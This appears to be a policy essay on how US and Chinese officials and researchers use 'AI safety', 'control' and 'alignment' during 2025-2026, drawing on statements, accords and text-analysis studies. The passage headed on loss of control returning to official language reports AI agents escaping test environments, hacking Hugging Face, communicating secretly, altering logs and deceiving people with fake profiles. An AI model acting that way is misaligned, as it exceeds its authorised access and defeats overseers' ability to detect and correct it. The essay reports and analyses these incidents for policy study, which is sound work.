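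The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the Paris summit where Vance spoke. Its leaders call it China's version of an AI safety institute. It brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other existing bodies and concentrates on catastrophic risks. But its main job is to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. One of its best-known members, the former diplomat Fu Ying, argued in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for working together.

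On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his Action Plan, China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and promised to guide the safe development of AI worldwide. The contrast with American "dominance" helped China diplomatically. Shared rules would also suit a country that is behind, because they would restrain the leader most.

The language became more specific in 2026. In May, three Chinese agencies published a joint policy meant to prevent "operational loss of control", according to Vesti.bg (2026), which retells a *Newsweek* report. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and in September TC260 put almost the same sentence into a new framework. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, said loss of control was appearing more often in official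 speeches and documents, and that China was watching American incidents closely.

Chinese writers also used those incidents to criticize the United States. Zhong called loss of control a real risk and asked leading companies everywhere to add safeguards, but blamed the Hugging Face break-in on America's preference for market forces over safety. In the same article, Zhong told countries not to put their own security above that of others or stretch the idea of national security to cover AI.

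### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. He listed six risks, taken here from the long extract on the financial site JRJ (2026).

| Risk | Chen's examples | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours and automated accounts | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
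| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of faster hacking | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | AI tools that gather data; Chinese users who enter secrets into foreign chatbots | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless users |
| Monopoly | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed models | Unnamed countries with a lead in AI |
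| Social disruption | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, bias and unclear responsibility | The technology, its users and outdated laws |
| Changes in warfare | AI that identifies targets | Rival armed forces |

None of the six is about AI escaping human control. In the first, Chen wrote that abuse of AI "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) translates it. He wants to protect the Party's rule from people using AI that follows their instructions. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless described the article as a warning about "runaway AI capabilities", which makes Chen sound much closer to American researchers than he was.

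His remedies also differ from theirs. He wanted firm Party leadership, a platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, new laws, and more research on chips and software. A domestic chip industry counts as an *anquan* measure here because dependence on foreigners is one of the dangers. Chen put "national security" in quotation marks when he accused other countries of restricting technology in its name, although he too was presenting AI as a national security matter and asking for tighter supervision.

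### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

Two months later, *Qiushi* published a different kind of warning. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the journal described an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is misalignment in the technical sense, with humanity as the referent object. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

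Some Chinese readers read 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than very fast progress, but the warning about human survival doesn't depend on that phrase. The article may express the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy, and it did not call for AI development to slow down.

Chen's article and *Qiushi*'s are compatible, since a government can fear both that its enemies will use AI against it and that AI will stop obeying anyone. But they support different policies. Better monitoring of foreign propaganda would address the risk Chen put first and do nothing about an intelligence explosion. An agreement with Washington to limit the most powerful systems would mostly address the risk of an intelligence explosion and do little about propaganda.

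### American rivalry or older priorities?

Political security is the oldest of these meanings and the least influenced by the rivalry over AI. Zhang and Xu's fear that people will lose their attachment to the political system would make sense even if the United States had no AI companies. China had rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, a year before the first broad American chip restrictions. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reports that Xi chaired a meeting in May 2023 that called for protecting political security and improving the security governance of data and AI.

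Rivalry has still changed how officials express it. Five of Chen's six risks involve foreign governments or hostile groups, and he named two American models. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a *New York Times* report, the law professor Henry Gao concludes that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry rather than as a shared humanitarian mission.

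American policy explains more of the demand for independent technology. Yang argues that outside restrictions can push China to innovate, as Sacks feared. The concern about loss of control has a third origin, in exchanges between Chinese and foreign scientists. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scientists can influence Chinese policy because not every idea in it starts with Xi.

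### What China means by AI safety

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how much these meanings had in common with Western ones. Jack Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and Singer had cited the companies' December 2024 pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus on the need for safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, responding to them and to Sheehan, wrote that ten of the 17 signatories had helped write the March 2025 standards, which were already in preparation when the companies signed the pledge. He inferred that by "AI safety and security" the companies probably meant a Party-led system that puts political security first.

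Colville has good evidence for what Chinese law makes compulsory. His inference about the pledge is weaker, because a company can help write censorship rules it cannot avoid and also worry about AI that escapes control. The order of a list of 31 risks also does not prove that regulators ignore those near the bottom. Colville himself thought scientists on both sides were right to discuss catastrophic risks.

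Singer and colleagues base their more hopeful account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They think the association's experts are genuinely worried and that the experts' ideas may be reaching Xi. But they suspect the government backed the association mainly to gain a voice abroad, and in June 2025 they found that the association had not yet led to rigorous safety tests of Chinese models. They agree with Colville on many of the facts and differ mostly on whether the experts' concerns will influence a government with other priorities. Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article of the following year fit the hopeful view better.

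Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, reading 44 government and company documents in the original languages. They also found common ground, with at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But two governments can both worry about harmful content and still disagree about what is harmful. The documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, before Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, and the change in American policy has probably removed some of the overlap.

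Regime security might even bring the two countries' concerns closer, since an AI that nobody controls would not obey the Party either. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepts this in the Los Angeles Times, but calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind. Beijing could try to keep its own systems under control and leave Washington to deal with American ones.

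Chinese regulators could settle part of the dispute without negotiation. They can already keep a chatbot off the market if it fails their political tests. Also refusing to approve models that resisted shutdown or deceived their operators would be better evidence of concern about loss of control than more speeches would be.

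## 2026: loss of control returns to official language

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". Officials could read the phrase as excluding loss of control, because nobody could demonstrate it in advance. A year later, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into real systems.

About 700 of the agents OpenAI was testing took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI did not know they had escaped until Hugging Face told the company, and that the agents had communicated secretly and altered their activity logs. In a similar incident, Anthropic's agents set up fake profiles to deceive people. OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September, and one of its models had written instructions that included "You do not answer to corporations or governments".

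OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of its safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

The incidents only partly fit the technical meaning of loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, but people could stop them once they knew what was happening. Even so, politicians could no longer say the danger was only theoretical. Over the summer, some of Trump's officials, alarmed by the newest models, had come around to supporting a loose federal framework for releasing them. But in September Trump called the fears a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection Americans needed was a strong and smart president.

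### What American politicians called the threat

In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Transformer. He used "AI safety" to refer to which country sets the standard, not to preventing accidents. Around the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to argue for international cooperation.

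China's 2025 standards put violations of core socialist values at the top of their list of risks, and countries that adopted them would get censored models. But Bessent wrote "any nation", which includes Britain, whose institute tests models for signs of autonomy. An American standard could also fail to require checks on whether a model resists being switched off.

The argument intensified in September, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned of catastrophe. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. Johnson replied that if Congress rushed the rules, the United States "will lose the race to China", which he called "a threat to every single American". A few days earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had said that if there were going to be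 killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", to provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

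| Speaker | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Another nation sets the global standard for AI | American standards |
| Cruz | Chinese killer robots | If such robots must exist, American ones |
| Johnson | Hasty regulation loses the race | No rushed laws |
| Amodei | AI advances too fast to be made safe, and autocracies catch up | A slower pace, with democracies well ahead |

Cruz's preference for American robots makes sense if the robots follow orders, because most Americans would rather their own side gave those orders. If the robots have stopped following orders, it matters little which country built them. Johnson objected to haste, so in principle he could accept a law that took longer to write. But when the Democrats asked him about the dangers of AI, he described China as the danger.

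Amodei was the only one of the four to combine the two dangers, and his reasoning resembles Aschenbrenner's of 2024, in which a leader uses part of its lead for safety work. If China keeps its usual pace whatever the United States does, the extra time gained before China catches up cannot exceed the lead itself. CAISI estimated the American lead at eight months in spring 2026. If American companies worked at half speed, China would catch up after 16 months. The Americans would by then have made eight months' worth of normal progress, so they would have gained eight extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, China would catch up after eight months, and they would again have gained eight.

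A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead, however it spreads out the slowdown. That is a good reason for Amodei to want a bigger lead. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because a follower that learns from American models would also slow down when American development did. An agreement with China could provide much more time, but Chinese leaders have little reason to slow down so that the United States can stay as far ahead as possible.

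Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, put the company's view more simply: "You cannot do safety from second place." A company in second place can make its own models safe, but it can't decide how careful the leader will be.

### Beijing's reply

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, China's Foreign Ministry complained of "narratives of threat" that disrupt the global governance of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead would not change that view.

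China's government accepted that AI could escape human control but rejected a slowdown, much as many American officials did. Xi had warned of "loss of control" in June and returned to the subject in July. Each side also said the other was using the danger for its own advantage. Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

### The White House Accord

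On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, whose full title ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* gives as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four steps. Each company promises to:

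1. monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same things
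4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed

The promise about unintended hacking closely matches what had happened that summer. "Alignment" also has something close to its technical sense here, which it never had in the White House's Action Plan of July 2025. The signatories promised technology that "behaves as intended", much as governments at Bletchley in 2023 had written of alignment with "human intent". The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in any of the four steps.

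The intent seems to be the developer's. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said after the meeting that he wanted people to have confidence that the technology "works in the way we intended", according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. Four days earlier, a federal appeals court had let the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk because Claude behaved as Anthropic intended and not as the Pentagon wanted. The four steps include no way to settle such a disagreement.

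"Controls", in the plural, has a third meaning, from company accounting. An internal control is a procedure that prevents mistakes and fraud, such as a rule that two managers must sign for a large payment. Outside auditors check the procedures, and a committee of the board reads their reports. The Accord applies this arrangement to AI. It aims for control in the technical sense, but the auditors will check procedures, and a company could follow all its procedures and still have a model that evades them.

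Financial auditors also work to common rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single testing method and names no common auditor, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, each company can largely decide what its auditor will measure. Audits also depend on honest records, and the agents in July had altered records, so an auditor would have to check whether the AI system had tampered with the evidence.

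The Accord isn't a law, and none of its four steps requires a company to delay a release. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. That became somewhat more likely in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, though Trump could veto a bill.

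Remarks made around the signing reflected the rivalry with China, although the four steps did not mention China. Amodei told reporters that "we can win and we can win safely". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described a consensus that American leadership in AI was the most important thing for national security.

The "Super Intelligence" in the Accord's title is the name for AI that Trump ordered agencies to adopt the same day. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order applied the name to exactly the systems the law already called AI, and gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. So the Accord is mostly about models that companies were already training and selling, and is not an agreement on whether to build machines far beyond human ability.

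### One dialogue with two names

The new term had already caused diplomatic trouble. Trump and Xi had discussed AI "guardrails" in Beijing in May. China's government said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm the agreement. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

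When Xi visited Washington in late September, both governments announced a dialogue. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", on "risks and benefits related to SI", and claimed that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. According to Reuters, Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the new term, which is not the same as adopting it.

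Both accounts include a channel for reporting incidents, but Berkowitz found it unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. This would look the same to officials in Beijing as an attack that Washington ordered. A call explaining that the agent had escaped might prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. American officials would probably have to share evidence, such as the company's test records, to be believed.

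Trump did not sound ready to share much. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, which is longer than CAISI's estimate.

### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, closing the gap that had let them rent computing power abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

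China published a written account of the meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), taken from Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that it always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report of the same remark with "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, but the second half of Xi's remark clearly refers to control in the technical sense.

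The White House had published no account of its own by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The American version therefore comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the September dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Form of the November account | Spoken remarks | Written statement |
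| Human control, November | People must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
| Next step, November | "Joint guardrails", without details | More "communication and coordination" |

Bessent told CNBC that the leaders wanted people to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and had agreed not to let it be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule is much stricter than the second. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break a rule about "any" military decision, but probably not one about "major" actions. The Pentagon's own directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and in January Hegseth had told the armed forces to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment". If Bessent meant the first rule literally, American policy would have to change. Xi's sentence applies to all AI, not specifically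 to weapons.

At the White House on 20 November, Trump said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

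At the same press conference, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He wanted to sell China only older chips and to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. The Chinese economist Cui Fan concluded that Washington was looking for a way to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

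Little had been added by the start of December. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column of 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) complained that safety talks were supposed to have taken place alongside the Shenzhen meeting but that China's account mentioned them in a single line. She called Bessent's rule on military autonomy the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. She was more encouraged by China's plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and by a Chinese planning official who said that no single company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami later that month.

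### Both meanings in the same statements

In 2026 these words kept the meanings they had taken on from the rivalry, but loss of control now appeared alongside them, often in the same speech and sometimes in the same sentence. In February 2025, by contrast, Vance had mentioned safety in Paris mainly to dismiss it. By the autumn of 2026, an American president who wanted to win the race also felt he had to promise guardrails. The head of an AI company wanted to slow down, but still promised that America would stay ahead.

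People connected the two aims differently, though. Amodei thinks winning makes safety possible. Thorbecke argues the reverse, that a country has to control its AI in order to win, because "the fastest race car in the world is useless if you can't steer it". Trump's position is the hardest to predict, because he stated both aims without saying which he would put first if they conflicted. In September he ruled out brakes, and in November he promised guardrails, which keep a car on the road without slowing it down.

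The new language might also fade. KJZZ notes that Trump made his promise while under pressure over technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A few quiet months could ease that pressure. The chip restrictions, by contrast, are rules that officials enforce whether or not AI is in the news.

Some researchers think the two governments could reduce the danger while still competing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own national security, whatever the other does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a grand agreement is the right way to approach China, but thinks the two sides could share cybersecurity methods and work together to keep AI from terrorists.

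Sheehan's approach suits precautions that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, such as keeping its own agents from breaking into its own banks. It helps less with precautions that take time. The trade specialist Alex Capri thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, each will adopt the first kind of precaution on its own, but neither will hold back a powerful model for months of testing unless it can see that the other is doing the same.

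## What text studies show, and whether practice followed the words

Quotations from Trump, Xi and Amodei show that both the older and the newer meanings were in use in 2026, but they don't show how common each meaning was or when it spread. To find that out, researchers have to count words across many texts. Published counts support only part of the claim that rivalry with China changed the words' meanings.

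### "Control" in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts by government bodies, technical experts and news media, which they chose for their authority or influence. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "control", "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. The table gives some of their results.

| | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" | With "risk" | With "threat" |
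|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 13 | 106 | 14 |
| Security | 29 | 25 | 145 | 90 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 | 27 | 11 |

"Control" appeared with "catastrophic" three times as often as with "adversary". The reverse would be expected if "control" had come to mean mainly keeping AI from China. The reverse was also more likely by chance, because "adversary" is on the list of the most frequent codes and "catastrophic" is not. In these texts, the language of rivalry appeared with "militarization" much more often than with "control".

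This is evidence that the new meaning didn't simply replace the old one, but it doesn't show how common each meaning was, because a single code covers loss of control, export controls and perhaps arms control. Some of the 41 passages could be about export controls meant to prevent a catastrophe, since the Commerce Department justified its 2025 diffusion rule partly by citing the danger of biological weapons.

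The totals also combine texts of very different lengths. Aschenbrenner's essays run to 165 pages and the Center for AI Safety's text is a single sentence, so a few long documents may supply most of the 41. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells submitted their article in November 2024, two months before Trump returned to office, so it can't show what changed in 2025.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's conclusion that defence and security bodies tend to write about threats, and civilian departments about risks, is better supported. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20% of all the codes they applied and "militarization" under 2%. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which they date to 2019, "regulation" made up 3% and "militarization" 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. In a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, "militarization"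 reached 44%.

They also considered whether the difference depended on who was president, since most of the threat-based texts dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They called the evidence inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in 2020 resembled the risk-based texts. If the agency matters more than the president, official language could change just because the government moves AI work from a civilian office to a security one.

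### The neighbours of "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China. They joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then moved a window 15 terms wide along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then built a network for each government, linking terms that shared a window more often than chance would predict. They kept links for a few essential terms, such as "safety", even if they failed this test, as long as the raw counts were high enough.

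They measured the strength of each link by normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, then

NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x,y).

The top of the fraction measures how much more or less often the terms appear together than they would by chance. The bottom scales the result from −1, for terms that never appear together, to 1, for terms that always do. A score of 0 means that they appear together as often as they would by chance.

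Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows and "robustness" in 20. They would share two windows by chance, but they share ten, so the NPMI is 2.32/6.64, or 0.35. Suppose also that "risk" appears in 400 windows and shares 50 with "safety". They would share 40 by chance, so the NPMI is only 0.07, although "risk" appears near "safety" five times as often as "robustness" does. NPMI is good at finding words distinctively associated with a term, but it can give a high score to a word that rarely occurs.

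| Texts | Closest neighbours of "safety" (NPMI) | Windows the top neighbour shares with "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27) | 715 of 975 |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation (0.23) | 14 of 15 |
| China (*anquan*) | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) | 128 of 135 |

Guo and Zhang infer that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as an engineering system to make reliable, and China as part of the social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning the three governments use the same words for different things, so they can't coordinate just by agreeing on the words.

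The Chinese result fits the emphasis on political security in Chinese law. *Anquan* is so common in the Chinese texts that no neighbouring term can score very high, so the low scores do not mean that the links are weak. For example, "rights and interests" scored only 0.23, although every window that contained it also contained *anquan*.

The evidence for the American result is much weaker. A term that occurs once in a text normally falls within exactly 15 windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15. The claim that American policy treats safety as an engineering property therefore rests mainly on two words that were probably mentioned only once each. "Harm" is a better-supported neighbour of "safety", sharing 147 windows with it and scoring 0.18.

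Each 15-term window probably also covers more than 15 words of the original text. Guo and Zhang's scores can be reproduced by assuming that the American texts produced about 2,000 windows in all, but Biden's order alone is far longer than 2,000 words. They seem to have removed most ordinary words before forming the windows, so 15 terms may span several sentences.

It is also unclear which American texts Guo and Zhang used, because they name only Biden's order and print no list. In their counts, "automated system" occurs 209 times, "privacy" 72 times, "discrimination" 49 times and "safety" 26 times, while "education" and "employment" are among the most influential terms in the network. These terms seem to fit the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden's White House published in 2022, better than his order. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) lists the Blueprint's five protections,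 which include data privacy and safeguards against algorithmic discrimination. If Guo and Zhang included the Blueprint, a civil rights document from before their stated period of 2023 to 2025 dominates their American results.

Neither "China" nor "adversary" is among the 49 terms they list for the United States. They also combine all three years, so their network can't show whether "safety" was linked to different terms under Trump than under Biden.

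Even a sound network would not prove that governments can't coordinate. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Biden's order and a 2023 paper by the Chinese company Tencent both proposed using AI against cyber threats. Officials could agree on a task like that without sharing a definition of safety. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that officials' actions may differ from their policy texts.

### Who talks about China

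Talk about China may have grown partly because the speakers changed. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, used a computer model to sort testimony from 28 congressional hearings on AI by topic. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports that Republicans were "far more likely" to raise China and competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and labour. The summary gives no counts, but if it is right, Republican control of the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025 would have increased official talk about China even if no politician had changed their mind.

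A witness at three hearings judged in the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern about AI by mid-2025. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Republicans cited the race to support coal power and lighter regulation, while the Democrat Gregory Meeks cited it to support stricter controls on chip exports. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy. These are only examples, since neither article counts how often members made such statements.

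Some of the language is also older than the debate over ChatGPT. Roll Call quotes Ted Cruz warning in 2016 against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia, nine years before his committee's hearing on winning the AI race. Zhang and Wang, in *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China*, found a surge of bills about China in the three Congresses from 2017 to early 2023. Politicians may therefore have added AI to a contest they were already describing in these terms.

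Democratic values also came up in Congress before Altman wrote his article about them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. One of the three main themes she found was what she calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies' AI promotes the country's values and interests. At the first hearing, where Altman was a witness, Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Leach chose representative quotations and did not count words, so her study shows that the idea was present in 2023 but not how it spread.

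Word counts can mislead when they compare different kinds of document. The G7 statement in which Kraus found no "safety" was about prosperity, while the ministers' plan from the year before was about AI in the workplace. Broad categories can also hide changes in wording. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) puts 20 AI policy texts in one group called "Safety & Security". That may suit its purpose, but a study that used this category could not detect governments replacing one word with the other.

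A change of meaning is easier to see when the speaker stays the same. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks the vocabulary of OpenAI's website. Phrases containing "safety" increased fivefold in 2023 and 2024 and became associated with risk and governance. In OpenAI's early technical writing, "policy" was a reinforcement learning term for the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Later it increasingly referred to rules for users and proposals to governments. OpenAI's staff and readers also changed over those years, but a claim that "control" or "alignment" changed meaning needs this kind of evidence.

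### Whether conduct changed too

In July 2025 Trump contrasted his Action Plan with Biden's "crazy rules", but Whitford (2025) saw "a certain continuity" between the two administrations in studying and testing advanced models. Official language changed more than the studying and testing did.

Practice sometimes changed before the words did. The chip restrictions began a year before Biden's order made "safe, secure, and trustworthy" the official phrase, and NIST changed its instructions to outside researchers three months before "safety" was dropped from the American institute's name. Britain's institute changed much less when it was renamed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the institute's fundamental objectives "remained unchanged", though its source for this is the government department that renamed the institute.

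The available budget figures don't show whether the British or American institute gained or lost money when its name changed. That would require annual budgets from before and after, broken down by subject. Kraus reports that Britain announced £100 million in early 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, but doesn't say how many years the money had to last. The Associated Press's 2026 figure for the American institute is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain.

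The evidence on staff is similar. Britain's new team on criminal misuse and the planned move of American officials to the White House are organisational changes, but neither comes with figures for how many people work on loss of control before and after.

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the American institute published at least five evaluations of Chinese models. The early ones included political questions, while later ones concentrated on hacking and biology. This work matches the institute's new duty to examine adversaries' systems, so in this case practice followed the words.

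But publications are a poor sample of an agency's work. An institute that depends on American companies' cooperation has good reason to publish the flaws of Chinese models and report those of American ones privately. Much of the institute's testing of new models before release may never become public. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, so anyone counting its papers would have concluded that its testing had stopped too.

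The British institute's 2025 results included signs of autonomy, which suggests that it was still studying loss of control, but the results don't show what share of its effort went to that work.

### A study that could separate the causes

If "control" means denying AI to China more often than it used to, the same people may have changed how they use the word, different people may now be using it, or a new government may have changed what officials are supposed to say. The timing of the change alone can't show which of these happened. DeepSeek's R1 appeared on the day Trump took office, so any later change could be a response to either event.

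A better study would follow individual speakers. It could work as follows:

1. **Collect the uses.** Researchers gather every sentence from 2021 to 2026 in which an American official, legislator or witness uses one of the four words about AI, with the speaker's name, office and party. Much of the material exists. *C-QUERI* (2025) provides questions and answers from congressional hearings, with members' party and majority status. *Politics of Feelings* (2026) uses 1.77 million speeches from Congress, though they end in 2024. The AGORA archive has plain-text copies of official documents such as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).
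2. **Classify each use without knowing who said it.** Coders see the passage with the speaker, party and date removed, and decide what the speaker wants to protect and against what. They need written rules for hard cases, like those in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which sort statements on climate into those that present it as a security threat, those that do not, and borderline ones. For "control", keeping chips from China would count as denial and an off switch as oversight. A sentence about stolen weights might count as both.
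3. **Separate changed usage from changed speakers.** For each speaker i, let wᵢ be that speaker's share of all uses of the word, and mᵢ the share of the speaker's own uses that have the denial sense. The change in the overall share between two periods is

Σ w̄ᵢΔmᵢ + Σ m̄ᵢΔwᵢ,

where Δ marks a change between the periods and a bar marks their average. The first sum comes from speakers who changed how they used the word, and the second from changes in who spoke. The invented figures below treat each party as one speaker.

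| | Share of all uses, 2023 | Share of all uses, 2025 | Denial sense, 2023 | Denial sense, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Republicans | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Both parties | 100% | 100% | 32% | 42% |

The denial sense rises by ten percentage points. Five of those points come from Democrats using the word differently, and five from Republicans using it more often. A simple count would make all ten look like a change of meaning. Changes in usage can't be measured for people who spoke in only one of the two periods, so the researchers would have to report them separately.

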